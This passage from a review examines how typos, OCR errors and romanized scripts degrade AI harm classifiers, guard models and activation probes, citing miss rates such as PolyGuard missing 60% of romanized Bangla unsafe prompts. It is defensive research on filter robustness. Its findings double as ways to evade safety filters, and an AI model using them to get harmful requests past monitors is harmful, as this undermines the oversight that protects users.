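Large gaps of this kind also occur without noise. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested several safety classifiers on clean English prompts. The three listed here are guard models from 2024, so their scores are out of date, but the contrast between the two columns still applies.

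| Guard model | AUC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 93.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The filter missed about 70% of harmful prompts despite an AUC of 0.939, when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The test set had 750 harmless prompts, a third of them chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the threshold depended on the seven or eight that scored highest.

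A service cannot easily solve the problem by accepting more false positives. Suppose it receives a million messages a day, 1,000 of them harmful. At a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 9,990 harmless messages a day. Raising the rate to 5% would bring the probe's detection on noisy prompts back to 96.7%, but the service would then flag 49,950 harmless messages a day. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues for testing safety models at the operating points where they will run, because average measures often hide what happens at very low false-positive rates.

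A filter's false-positive rate can be much higher on the messages a service receives than on the clean text used to set its threshold. Developers set the threshold by scoring a collection of harmless texts and choosing the cut-off that leaves the permitted share above it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, did this with 200 tidy, curated instructions and a limit of 5%. One detector, which reads the activations of the older model Llama 2, then flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts in one collection from real users and 20.0% in another. Real prompts differ from curated ones in subject and style as well as spelling, so typos may explain only part of the increase.

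### Edits in one place and edits everywhere

David and colleagues also compared probes that read different parts of the message. They tested each probe once with the slips near the end and once with a typo in every second word. The table shows how much detection changed, in percentage points, at a 1% false positive rate.

| What the probe reads | Edits near the end | Edits throughout |
|---|---|---|
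| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| All tokens, plain average | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| All tokens, weighted by learned importance | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| All tokens, strongest signals only | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A probe that reads only the last token is vulnerable to errors just before it. A more complex classifier didn't help; a small neural network at the same position lost 12.5 points. Averaging over many tokens dilutes a local edit until it hardly matters. But when half the words contain typos, a plain average over the whole message includes all the damage, and the probe that was safest against local edits becomes the worst of the five. Probes that pick out the most informative tokens do better, probably because a few undamaged signals can be enough, as in a text with several cue words.

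Training on noisy prompts, one of the remedies in the study, recovered much of the loss from local edits. Unfamiliar material was a bigger problem than typos. When the team held out a whole dataset from training and tested on it, the last-token probe caught on average only 38.9% of malicious prompts at 1% false positives, even with clean text. Local edits lowered that by a further 3.5 points. The 97.4% on clean prompts therefore applies to familiar kinds of text, and the rate on other kinds would be much lower even before any typos.

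### How a model can understand what its filter misjudges

The language models mostly coped with the edits that misled the probe. David and colleagues generated responses to clean and edited versions of 100 prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare them. It judged that the edited prompt had been understood as the same request in 94.6% of 594 pairs. One prompt asked for the capital of "Crance". Llama replied that the user probably meant France and named Paris, although the typo and other small edits had rotated the activation at the end of the message by 44.2 degrees.

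In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models recover words from fragments. They fed models correctly spelled questions one character at a time, then checked, layer by layer, whether the activations resembled the embeddings of the original tokens. In Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model, they recovered up to 96.8% of the original tokens on a set of easy science questions, and the model's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points. When they removed the recovered words from the activations in the early layers, accuracy dropped sharply. Removing them only in later layers had little effect, which suggests that the model rebuilds words early and then works with them.

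Wrong letters are harder to handle than unusual splits, because the model also has to work out what the writer meant. Tsuji and colleagues gave models short definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word. On questions each model had answered correctly with clean text, inserting one stray character into an important word reduced accuracy to 86% for Gemma 2's smallest version and 95% for its largest. Switching off the 0.5% of artificial neurons that responded most strongly to typos lowered the smallest version's score to 73%, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. The same neurons also mattered for clean text, so they seem to process language generally as well as repair typos.

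Large models can handle much heavier damage. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted a meaningless character after every character of school maths problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, but Qwen3-30B's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%, even though it could reason before answering.

Even ordinary levels of noise can reduce a language model's understanding of text. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with simulated keyboard errors in up to 12 languages. With typos in 10% of words, the Qwen models' average score on a reading test fell from over 50 to about 45. They judged whether one sentence follows from another almost as well as before. At higher typo rates, maths scores fell most, from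 about 40 to 27 when 70% of words had typos. A filter's task is closer to the sentence judgement than to maths, so accurate filtering may still be possible on noisy text.

A probe can still fail where the model succeeds, because it applies fixed weights to one layer's activations, often at one position. If it was trained only on clean prompts, it had no examples from which to learn which changes in those activations come from typos and don't matter. The model may recover while writing its answer, because it can draw on every earlier token, including undamaged ones, and can write out a corrected version of the text. Without its reasoning mode, Qwen3-30B correctly rewrote 22.4% of Zhuo and colleagues' noisy maths problems and solved 93% of those. When it went straight to the answer, it solved 33%.

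A drop in confidence is also more likely to change the verdict of a filter with a strict threshold than a model's answer to a question. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of "Crance", and the typo lowers its confidence that the word means France from 99% to 60%. France is still the most likely reading, so the model still answers Paris. But if a typo lowers a probe's score from 0.99 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.90, the verdict changes.

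A separate guard model has its own tokenizer and rebuilds damaged words with its own layers, and it may do this less well if it is much smaller than the chatbot it protects. When Qwen3 models read maths problems one character at a time, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter version fell from 95.6% to 93.0%, while the accuracy of the 0.6-billion-parameter version fell from 58.9% to 24.0%. Greater size does not reliably solve the problem, since Altıntaş and colleagues found only a modest gain when they compared otherwise similar models of 300 million and 7 billion parameters.

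A chatbot can still refuse a harmful request that a filter misses, but noise sometimes affects that decision too. In *Latent Undertow*, the edits changed whether the model refused in 27 of 294 pairs of malicious prompts. The model became more cautious in 12 pairs and more willing to help in 15, mostly when every second word contained a typo.

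## How much do scanning and typing errors cost harm classifiers?

Scanning and typing errors weaken some filters much more than others. In a Polish test of guard models and general chatbots, the same random errors lowered one model's macro F1 from 0.927 to 0.913 and another's from 0.827 to 0.506. There is less evidence on scanned text, because most studies either mix scanning errors with other noise or measure something other than harmfulness.

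### Clean and noisy Polish

Krasnodębska and colleagues built the PL-Guard test from prompts and chatbot answers that annotators had sorted into safe texts and 14 categories of harm. They took 50 texts from each category and 200 safe ones, then made a noisy copy of every text. A program made 1 to 20 edits to each copy, choosing their number, type and place at random. The edits included lost accents, keyboard slips, scanning errors, and missing, extra or swapped characters.

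The team trained three models on clean text: HerBERT, a small Polish language model; Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta; and PLLuM, a Polish adaptation of Meta's Llama. It also tested ready-made guard models, including the multilingual PolyGuard family, and prompted OpenAI's GPT models with a definition of each harm category. The table gives macro F1 for classifying text as safe or unsafe.

| Model | Clean | Noisy | Change |
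|---|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, smallest training set | 0.927 | 0.913 | −0.014 |
| HerBERT, largest training set | 0.935 | 0.879 | −0.056 |
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | −0.087 |
| Llama Guard 3, largest training set | 0.938 | 0.814 | −0.124 |
| PLLuM, largest training set | 0.929 | 0.748 | −0.181 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | −0.042 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 | −0.057 |
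| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 | −0.080 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.859 | 0.803 | −0.056 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.827 | 0.506 | −0.321 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.852 | 0.769 | −0.083 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.689 | 0.721 | +0.032 |

A classifier's score on clean text is a poor guide to its score on noisy text. Llama Guard 3, HerBERT and PLLuM, each trained on the largest training set, score within 0.01 of each other on clean text but differ by up to 0.13 on noisy text. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the newest models would do, though the spread between models is more likely to persist.

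### More training data, less robustness

The smallest training set had 6,487 hand-labelled Polish texts. The team then added 8,029 machine-translated texts from WildGuard's training data, and finally 135,497 Polish texts from PolyGuard's training data, which language models had translated and labelled.

| Training texts | HerBERT clean / noisy | Llama Guard 3 clean / noisy | PLLuM clean / noisy |
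|---|---|---|---|
| 6,487 | 0.927 / 0.913 | 0.889 / 0.782 | 0.815 / 0.721 |
| 14,516 | 0.931 / 0.901 | 0.886 / 0.789 | 0.891 / 0.794 |
| 150,013 | 0.935 / 0.879 | 0.938 / 0.814 | 0.929 / 0.748 |

Each addition to the training set slightly raised HerBERT's clean score and lowered its noisy one. The clean gain of 0.008 equals only five or six of the 900 texts, so it could easily be chance. The noisy loss of 0.034 equals about 25 texts if all of them were harmful texts that the model began to miss. All three models had their widest gap between clean and noisy scores with the largest training set, although Llama Guard 3's noisy score still rose.

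One possible reason is that the added texts taught the models to rely on exact wording, which noise destroys. The added texts also differed from the originals in how they were translated and labelled, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A developer who looked only at scores on clean text would have chosen the largest training set for every model and ended up with the least robust version of HerBERT.

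Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that small specialised models can be more robust than much larger general ones. This holds for the version of HerBERT trained on the smallest dataset, but the version trained on the largest lost as much performance as GPT-4o-mini. HerBERT's strength is also limited to Polish. That second version scored only 0.638 on an English translation of the clean test.

### A model that scored higher on noisy text

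GPT-4.1-nano had a higher macro F1 on noisy text than on clean text with all three prompts. With a prompt that included one example per category, it scored 0.437 on clean text, about what a filter would get by flagging everything. If noise makes a model that flags nearly everything flag slightly fewer texts, the model will let through some harmless ones and its macro F1 can rise. GPT-4.1-nano's score for naming the right category of harm fell on noisy text with every prompt, so noise probably didn't help it understand the texts.

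GPT-4.1's large fall is also hard to interpret from macro F1 alone. On this test set, a filter would score about 0.51 if it missed 63% of the harmful texts and flagged no harmless ones, or if it caught every harmful text but flagged 93% of the harmless ones. GPT-4.1's category score fell too, from 0.783 to 0.492. This drop fits missed harmful texts better, because a model that flagged everything could still name most harms correctly.

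### What the Polish test shows about scanning

PL-Guard has no separate score for scanning errors, so a model that handles lost accents well and scanning errors badly could get the same overall result as a model that does the reverse. The number of edits also isn't adjusted for the length of the text. Ten single-character edits give a 100-character prompt a character error rate (CER) of 10%, but a 1,000-character answer a CER of 1%.

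Some edits changed many characters at once. One published example is a harmful sentence of 133 characters that takes 16 single-character corrections to restore, a character error rate (CER) of 12%. Ten of those corrections only put back accents, which Polish readers can usually supply easily. The random placement of the edits also differs from real scanning, where errors cluster on bad pages.

### Random errors in English tweets

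*Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (Abusaqer and Saquer, 2026) shows more clearly how losses grow with the amount of noise. Abusaqer and Saquer trained classifiers to sort hateful English tweets by whether they targeted age, ethnicity, gender, religion or something else. They then damaged a sample of 3,000 tweets by deleting, replacing or inserting random characters. The table gives the accuracy of their baseline, built on the 2019 language model RoBERTa.

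| Share of characters affected | Deleted | Replaced | Inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| 15% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 81.3% |

Averaged over the three kinds of error, accuracy fell by 4.8 points with the first 5% of damage, 6.1 with the next 5% and 7.5 with the last 5%, so losses grew slightly faster than the error rate. Accuracy still fell far less than the share of intact words, probably because tweets often contain several clues to their target.

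Inserted characters did the least damage, perhaps because the original letters were all still there. Removing 30% of words lowered accuracy to 87.0%, a slightly smaller drop than deleting 10% of characters caused. Replacing standard words with slang made no difference, but the scores were identical at all three levels of replacement, which suggests the procedure changed few words.

Abusaqer and Saquer's own model, RoBERTa-OTA, adds a small network that encodes how the five categories relate. They say this knowledge makes the model more robust. RoBERTa-OTA scored one point higher than the baseline on clean text and 2.5 points higher after 15% of characters were deleted, but it still lost 19.3 points, compared with the baseline's 20.8. When characters were replaced instead, the two models' losses were within a point of each other.

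Every tweet in the dataset was hateful, so the test doesn't show how many hateful tweets a filter would miss or how many harmless ones it would flag. Mistaking an attack on religion for an attack on ethnicity counts as an error here, but a filter that only has to flag hate would still classify the tweet correctly. The baseline did better on the clean sample than in the main evaluation, where it averaged 95.0%. The sample may have been easier or included tweets from the training data.

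### Realistic typing errors

Random edits imitate typing errors only crudely. Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that adds errors based on each language's keyboard layout. It picks longer words more often and favours errors towards the middle or end of a word. It replaces letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, and swaps two adjacent letters in a word only if a typist would use different hands for them. English speakers judged an average of 10 out of 15 of its sentences natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 for a program that ignored the keyboard.

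The test of 18 open models did not include harm classification. The closest task was judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, even the OLMo models, trained mainly on English, lost less than ten points when 70% of words contained typing errors.

These rates are per word rather than per character. If an average word has five letters and a space, an error in 10% of words gives a CER of about 2%, and an error in 70% of words gives about 12%. The lowest noise level in the tweet experiment was therefore more than twice the lowest level here.

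The type of error mattered most when errors were frequent. With errors in 70% of words, one Gemma model scored 61.9 on a reading test when the errors were realistic and 56.2 when they were the cruder ones. At 10%, the scores were 76.6 and 74.8. This suggests that tests with random edits, including the Polish and Twitter ones, may somewhat overstate the harm from ordinary typing errors. But misspellings collected from Wikipedia's edit history lowered the reading score further, to 52.7 at the 70% rate. That collection also contains swaps of one real word for another, which can change a sentence's meaning.

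Differences between languages could matter more to a filter. With errors in 10% of words, the Gemma models lost 9.4% of their average score in Hindi, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, but only 1.5% in German, and they gained slightly in English. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali and 5.6% in English. The comparison is rough because the set of tests varied between languages. Still, a service that measures its filter's robustness only in English could badly underestimate the losses in other languages.

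Training models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text, but typos often lowered those scores at least as much as they did for versions without this training. Adding more worked examples to the prompt barely changed the gap between clean and noisy text. Larger models were more robust in the Gemma and OLMo families, where the relative loss roughly halved from the smallest model to the largest, but not in the Qwen family.

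### False alarms in old newspapers

People who filter scanned archives for AI training data worry about false alarms as much as missed harm. Public-domain text is scarce, so wrongly rejected pages are hard to replace. Word lists do badly here too. In one collection of historical newspapers, Arnett and colleagues found that the many uses of "bitch" all referred to dogs or other animals.

Their trial of a web-trained toxicity classifier gave similarly poor results. The classifier scored a Bible passage about food laws and tithes at 0.99 out of 1, the same as an old newspaper report of a violent crime. It scored a French text about the inscription on a church bell at 0.97. Arnett and colleagues chose these passages as examples and did not count how often such errors occurred.

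The examples also don't separate the effects of old language from those of scanning errors. The Bible passage has archaic wording but no obvious misreadings, so scanning errors probably did not cause its high score. The bell text is in French, mostly in capitals, with old spellings and garbled accents, and any of these could explain its score. The team's announcement, *Detoxifying the Commons*, attributes the poor results to the combination of the collection's many languages, its age and its OCR errors.

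*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (Borenstein, 2024) treats OCR errors and archaic language as different kinds of noise that need different handling. Old spellings belong to the original text, which OCR errors obscure. Researchers could measure the effect of scanning alone by comparing a classifier's scores on the OCR output and on a checked transcript of the same page, because the age and subject of the text would be the same.

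### Toxic Commons and Celadon

Arnett and colleagues responded by building a dataset, Toxic Commons, and a classifier trained on it, Celadon. Toxic Commons has two million passages in nine languages from historical books and newspapers. The team first ran many of the passages through an OCR corrector. Meta's Llama 3.1 then rated each passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of prejudice, based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. The team wrote the rating instructions with the help of 15 human-labelled passages.

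Celadon was trained on about 640,000 of the rated passages. In testing, its ratings matched Llama 3.1's for 98.5% of passages on disability and 79.9% on violence. But 97.9% of the training passages had a disability rating of 0, so a classifier that always gave a rating of 0 would do almost as well on disability. When Arnett and colleagues adjusted for how common each rating was, agreement was 70% for disability and 75% for violence.

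These figures measure Celadon's agreement with another AI model, Llama 3.1. If Llama 3.1 mislabeled a badly scanned passage, Celadon would have learned the mistake, and the test would have counted it as correct. The evaluation covers only Celadon, so it doesn't show how much Celadon improves on the web-trained classifier. It also doesn't group passages by error rate, so it doesn't show whether Celadon's accuracy falls on the pages with the most errors.

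The pipeline also limits the damage from false alarms by letting Llama 3.1 classify flagged passages as harmless. Celadon adds up its five ratings and flags passages with high totals. Of those it doesn't clear, Llama 3.1 adds a content warning to the milder ones and rewrites the worst. Celadon takes five minutes to rate 100,000 passages, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama 3.1, so it makes sense to use Llama 3.1 only on flagged passages. However, this means Llama 3.1 doesn't check the harmful passages that Celadon misses.

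### A citation that does not support the claim

Arnett and colleagues cite *Measuring Intersectional Biases in Historical Documents* (Borenstein, Stańczak and colleagues, 2023) for the claim that OCR errors make toxicity classification less accurate. That study examined how 18th- and 19th-century Caribbean newspapers described people of different races and genders, for example which adjectives appeared with women and which with men, but it did not test a toxicity classifier.

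Borenstein and colleagues tested misspelt words by training word embeddings on the newspapers and picking 110 frequent misspellings. They checked whether the correct spelling was among the five words with the most similar embeddings. It was for up to 64% of the misspellings when the embeddings used whole words, but for at most 41% when they used subword tokens, even though more of the misspellings were then in the vocabulary.

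The result is some evidence that OCR errors can keep embeddings from capturing a damaged word's meaning. But the study used an older type of embedding, which gives a word the same values in every sentence, while modern language models can also use the surrounding text. The study doesn't estimate how many toxic passages a filter would miss.

### Losses at measured OCR error rates

The best measurements on real OCR text come from question answering. In *MultiOCR-QA*, Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025) asked language models questions about passages from historical documents, giving them either the raw OCR output or a corrected version. The table shows how often answers from Gemma 2 27B, a 2024 model, contained the correct wording.

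| Passages | Median CER | Corrected text | Raw OCR | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.3% | 53.2% | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 4.4% | 52.6% | 42.1% | 20.0% |

The French passages had fewer errors than the English ones but a larger loss, probably because most of the English "corrected" text came from an older dataset. GPT-3.5 had corrected that text and may have left some errors in or added new ones. On 513 English questions with manually checked text, the same model's score fell from 58.1% to 46.2%, a relative loss of 20%. An unreliable reference text can therefore make OCR noise look much less harmful than it is.

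German results were far worse, but human raters gave the German questions and answers such low marks that the figures mean little.

A filter would probably lose less than these models did, because it can reach the right verdict without reproducing any word correctly. The models' answers had to contain the exact wording, so a model that found the right name but copied its OCR error got no credit. On a looser measure based on similarity of meaning, Gemma 2 lost only 9% on the manually checked questions.

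Errors do more damage to tasks that depend on a few specific words. Piryani and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the F1 of software that finds names in text fell from 90% to 50% as CER rose from 2% to 30%. Looking for one slur in a short comment is more like finding names than judging the subject of a long article is.

None of the studies described here measured the share of harmful texts that a classifier catches at several known levels of OCR error. The tweet experiment has known error rates, but its errors are artificial and its texts are all hateful. PL-Guard has harmful and harmless texts but no error rates, and *MultiOCR-QA* has real scans with measured error rates but no harm labels. In a direct test, people would label transcripts for harm, and a classifier would then judge the matching OCR text at a fixed false-positive rate. Much of the material already exists in the collection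 behind *MultiOCR-QA*, which pairs 22 million characters of OCR output with reference transcripts in ten languages.

### Text inside images

Filters also depend on OCR when the harmful text is part of a picture, such as a meme or a screenshot. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a child-safety filter that classifies the image, extracts any text with OCR, and passes the text to a language model for a verdict. The filter's developers compared it with two models that process the whole image directly, using 44 images in which any sexual content was mainly in the words.

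| Filter | Unsafe images caught | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, with OCR | 25 of 25 | 8 of 19 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 21 of 25 | 14 of 19 |
| LlavaGuard | 14 of 25 | 7 of 19 |

Reading the text separately seems to help, but 25 unsafe images are too few for a firm estimate. A filter that misses one unsafe image in ten would still catch all 25 about 7% of the time. KidsNanny also flagged 42% of the safe images, a rate that few services could accept. Panchal and colleagues were testing their own company's product. They did not measure how accurately its OCR read the images, so the results don't show how often the filter would fail on a blurred screenshot or an unusual font, where the language model might receive damaged text or none.

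## What happens when text is written in another script?

Two of the three guard models in a recent Bangla test missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. Training another classifier on both scripts removed most of its drop in performance.

Transliteration changes a text's script but keeps its words, whereas translation replaces the words. "Rani fer7ana" is a transliteration of an Algerian Arabic sentence, and "I am happy" is a translation of it. If a filter interprets the sentence correctly in Arabic script but not in Latin letters, the failure comes from the script rather than the language.

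### How people write Arabic and Hindi in Latin letters

Romanized Arabic, often called Arabizi, uses digits for sounds that English and French lack. The "7" in "fer7ana", for example, is a breathy "h" made in the throat. In *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) asked 189 Arabic speakers to spell everyday words. Some of their answers follow.

| Word | Country | Most common spelling | Some other spellings |
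|---|---|---|---|
| قانون (law) | Egypt | qanoon (13 of 25) | qanon, kanoon, kanon |
| قديم (old) | Tunisia | 9dim (18 of 29) | gdim, kdim, 9adim |
| قديم (old) | Lebanon | adim (9 of 14) | 2adim, kadeem |
| رقيق (thin) | Morocco | r9i9 (14 of 21) | rqiq, re9i9 |
| رقيق (thin) | Lebanon | r2i2 (8 of 14) | rakik, r2e2 |

All three words contain the letter ق, which speakers pronounce differently from country to country. Moroccans and Tunisians mostly wrote it as "9", while Lebanese speakers wrote "2" or left it out. The average word had 3.8 different spellings in Lebanon and 6.6 in Algeria, although one spelling was often clearly the most common. A classifier can learn these common spellings, but only for the dialects in its training data. A rule meant to undo disguised English by replacing digits with similar-looking Latin letters would garble many of these words.

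Some respondents said they typed Arabic only in Latin letters. Respondents often said they used Latin letters because typing was faster, they didn't have to switch keyboards, or they were writing to people who can't read Arabic script. More people said their use had fallen than said it had risen, and ten Egyptians had stopped altogether. Keleg and colleagues recruited respondents through social media and research mailing lists, so these answers may not represent the wider population.

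People usually write casual messages that mix Hindi and English in Latin letters, according to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026). Spellings vary partly because the Devanagari script has 33 consonants and 13 vowels, compared with 21 and 5 in the Latin alphabet, as *Ceasing hate with MoH* (2021) points out. Writers have to choose how to represent the sounds that have no Latin letter of their own.

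### Early classifiers for romanized text

The first studies trained classifiers on romanized text but didn't measure the effect of the script. In *Offensive Language Detection in Under-resourced Algerian Dialectal Arabic Language*, Boucherit and Abainia (2022) labelled about 8,700 Facebook comments in Arabic script, Latin script or both. Their best classifier separated normal comments from offensive or abusive ones with 75.2% accuracy. Two neural networks scored about 52%, no better than calling every comment offensive.

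Boucherit and Abainia partly blame the lack of standard spelling. Their classifiers worked with whole words, so an unfamiliar spelling counted as an unknown word. They suggest using short runs of characters instead, because different spellings of a word usually share some of these runs.

Guellil, Adeel and colleagues (2021), in *Sexism detection*, reached an F1 of up to 86% on Algerian YouTube comments in Arabic, romanized Arabic, French and English. Of 5,000 comments, they kept only the 3,798 on which all three annotators agreed, which probably made the task easier.

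Neither Algerian study reports separate scores for each script, though at least one dataset would make this possible. *Toxic language detection* (Bensalem, Rosso and Zitouni, 2023), a review of 54 Arabic datasets, describes one on hate speech against African refugees in Algeria that labels each text as Arabic, romanized Arabic, French or English.

In *Hate-Speech Detection in Roman-Urdu*, Khan, Shahzad and Malik (2021) built a collection of over 5,000 romanized Urdu tweets, the first of its kind as far as they knew. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) reports that a simple classifier separated neutral from hostile tweets in that collection with 81% accuracy. Classifiers can therefore learn to work with romanized text, but these results don't show how much accuracy they lose when the script changes.

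### The same prompts in two scripts

*BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) measured that loss directly. The researchers had a translation model rewrite 2,049 Bangla prompts, 1,351 of them unsafe, in Latin letters without changing the words. They then gave both versions to three guard models and six general language models. The table shows results for the guard models and three of the general models.

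| Model | Unsafe missed, Bangla script | Unsafe missed, romanized | Safe flagged, Bangla script | Safe flagged, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 32.7% | 60.4% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 62.9% | 10.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 51.8% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 54.4% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 49.1% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Command A+ | 49.4% | 87.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% |

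When prompts were written in Latin letters, Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer unsafe ones but flagged almost 20 times as many safe ones. Subtracting the share of safe prompts flagged from the share of unsafe prompts caught combines the two effects into one score, which is zero for a filter that flags at random. Llama Guard 3 fell from 41.7 points to 28.4, PolyGuard from 65.0 to 34.0 and IndicGuard from 59.1 to 32.4, so all three became worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones.

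A filter that supports a language can be less accurate when that language is written in another script. IndicGuard, which was built for Indian languages, has a reported accuracy of 82% on prompts across the languages in its own tests (*IndicGuard*, 2026). In Kabir and colleagues' test, its accuracy was 76.4% in Bangla script and 56.9% in Latin letters.

The miss rates look high partly because "unsafe" includes offensive prompts that a chatbot may reasonably answer. On the most dangerous prompts alone, PolyGuard's miss rate rose from 16.2% to 44.5% and IndicGuard's from 16.4% to 51.5%.

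Mixing languages raised miss rates much less. In a third version, Kabir and colleagues replaced about 40% of the words with English, Hindi or Urdu ones and left the rest in Bangla script. PolyGuard's miss rate rose to 35.2% and IndicGuard's to 32.3%. A bilingual writer would also mix the grammar, so this version may be easier or harder for the filters than natural text.

Harmful answers did not increase as much as the filter's misses. With no filter, the six general models complied with 35.8% of the harmful requests in Bangla script and 34.0% in Latin letters. Four of them complied more often when the requests were in Latin letters, but Command A+ and TigerLLM complied much less often, apparently because they didn't understand the romanized text. A model that read romanized Bangla well would not have this accidental protection. With PolyGuard as a filter, average compliance rose from 19.6%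 in Bangla script to 22.5% in Latin letters.

The false-alarm figures probably understate the rate in ordinary traffic. Of the 698 safe prompts, 576 were customer complaints that a program had built from product reviews, which a filter can easily recognise as harmless. Nobody checked the romanized prompts by hand, and a machine's spelling is likely to be more regular than people's.

### Training on both scripts or converting back

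A developer can train the classifier on romanized text or convert the text back to its native script before classifying it (back-transliteration). Kabir and colleagues tested the first approach. They trained copies of the same small language model, each on one form of the prompts or on all three, then tested every copy on every form. The table shows macro F1, out of 100, for sorting prompts into four levels of severity.

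| Trained on | Tested on Bangla script | Tested on romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 39.4 |
| Romanized | 44.7 | 80.2 |
| Bangla script, romanized and mixed | 87.8 | 84.4 |

Training the classifier on one script barely improved its performance on the other. Training on all forms raised its score on romanized text by 45 points compared with training on Bangla script alone, without lowering its score on Bangla script.

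None of the studies described here tested back-transliteration on the same prompts, but the table shows the limit of what it could achieve. A perfect converter would turn each romanized prompt back into its Bangla original, and the classifier trained only on Bangla script would score 87.2. That is only 2.8 points more than the jointly trained classifier scores without conversion, and a real converter's mistakes could easily cancel the gain.

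Back-transliteration is more useful to a developer who can't retrain the filter. A perfect converter would cut PolyGuard's misses on romanized prompts from 60.4% to 32.7%. It would also cut Llama Guard 3's false alarms from 19.8% to 1.0%, but raise its misses from 51.8% to 57.3%.

The jointly trained classifier, also called BanglaShield, missed only 0.4% of unsafe romanized prompts. That figure is unlikely to hold in real use because the same program romanized the training and test prompts, so the classifier was never tested on unfamiliar spelling habits. It could also have learned that prompts resembling customer complaints were safe, which would have helped it on most of the safe test prompts.

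### What back-transliteration gets wrong

Ambiguous words are the most obvious problem. "Matar" can mean "airport" (مطار) or "rain" (مطر) in several Arabic dialects, so a converter needs context to choose between them. Romanized Bangla uses "s" for several consonants and loses vowel length, as romanized Hindi often does. If the converter chooses the wrong word, the classifier can receive correctly spelled text with a different meaning.

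Some rules for converting romanized Arabic into Arabic script work in one country and fail in another. In Keleg and colleagues' survey, Egyptian, Lebanese and Tunisian writers used "8" for غ, a sound similar to a French "r", while Algerians and Moroccans used it for ه, an ordinary "h". Without information about the writer's dialect, a converter may choose the wrong letter. In Lebanese "adim", the first consonant is missing, so the converter has to restore it.

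Names are hard to transliterate because the surrounding sentence often gives no clue to their spelling. *Evaluating Cross-lingual Knowledge Consistency in Code-Mixed vis-a-vis Indian Languages using IndicKLAR* (2026) reports that language models converting questions from native scripts into Latin letters sometimes replaced a name with a similar-sounding one. At other times they converted only the name and left the rest of the question unchanged. Converting from Latin letters into a native script is probably harder, since the converter has to restore distinctions that the Latin spelling has lost. In a threat, the wrong name could hide whom the writer is threatening.

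An Urdu sentence can contain English words, such as "meeting" and "attend" in an example from *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026). When the whole sentence is in Latin letters, a converter has to decide which words to leave unchanged. This is harder for spellings that both languages share, such as "main" in Hindi and English.

As with typos, small error rates add up. If a converter had a 95% chance of getting each word right, independently of the others, it would convert only 29% of 24-word prompts without a mistake.

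Hassan and Hossain limit this risk by keeping the original prompt and adding Bangla equivalents for common romanized words. A wrong conversion can then add misleading evidence, but it doesn't erase the original. With their guard in front of a small Bangla chatbot, 3 of 41 unsafe prompts in standard Bangla got an unsafe answer, as did 3 of 41 in romanized Bangla. They also trained the guard on romanized prompts and didn't test it without the added words, so the result doesn't show whether those words helped.

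### Why translation tests measure something else

Kara-Isitt and colleagues had five language models label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, then label English translations of the same posts. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model. Each model labeled between 2.4% and 9.9% of the posts normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English. The study calls these posts "missed in Urdu", but some could be false alarms in English, because the measure doesn't use human labels.

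Part of the difference also comes from the translation. On a sample of 125 posts, Google's translations changed 12.0% to 15.2% of the labels, while those from NLLB, an open system, changed 19.2% to 24.8%. Labels changed least for romanized posts. This seems to conflict with the Bangla results, but the romanized posts came from different datasets and were compared with English, not with the same posts in Urdu script.

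In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested guards that check each action an AI agent is about to take, such as sending a payment. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili or Amharic and left everything else unchanged, including the proposed action. Any change in the verdict beyond a guard's normal variation therefore came from the language of the request.

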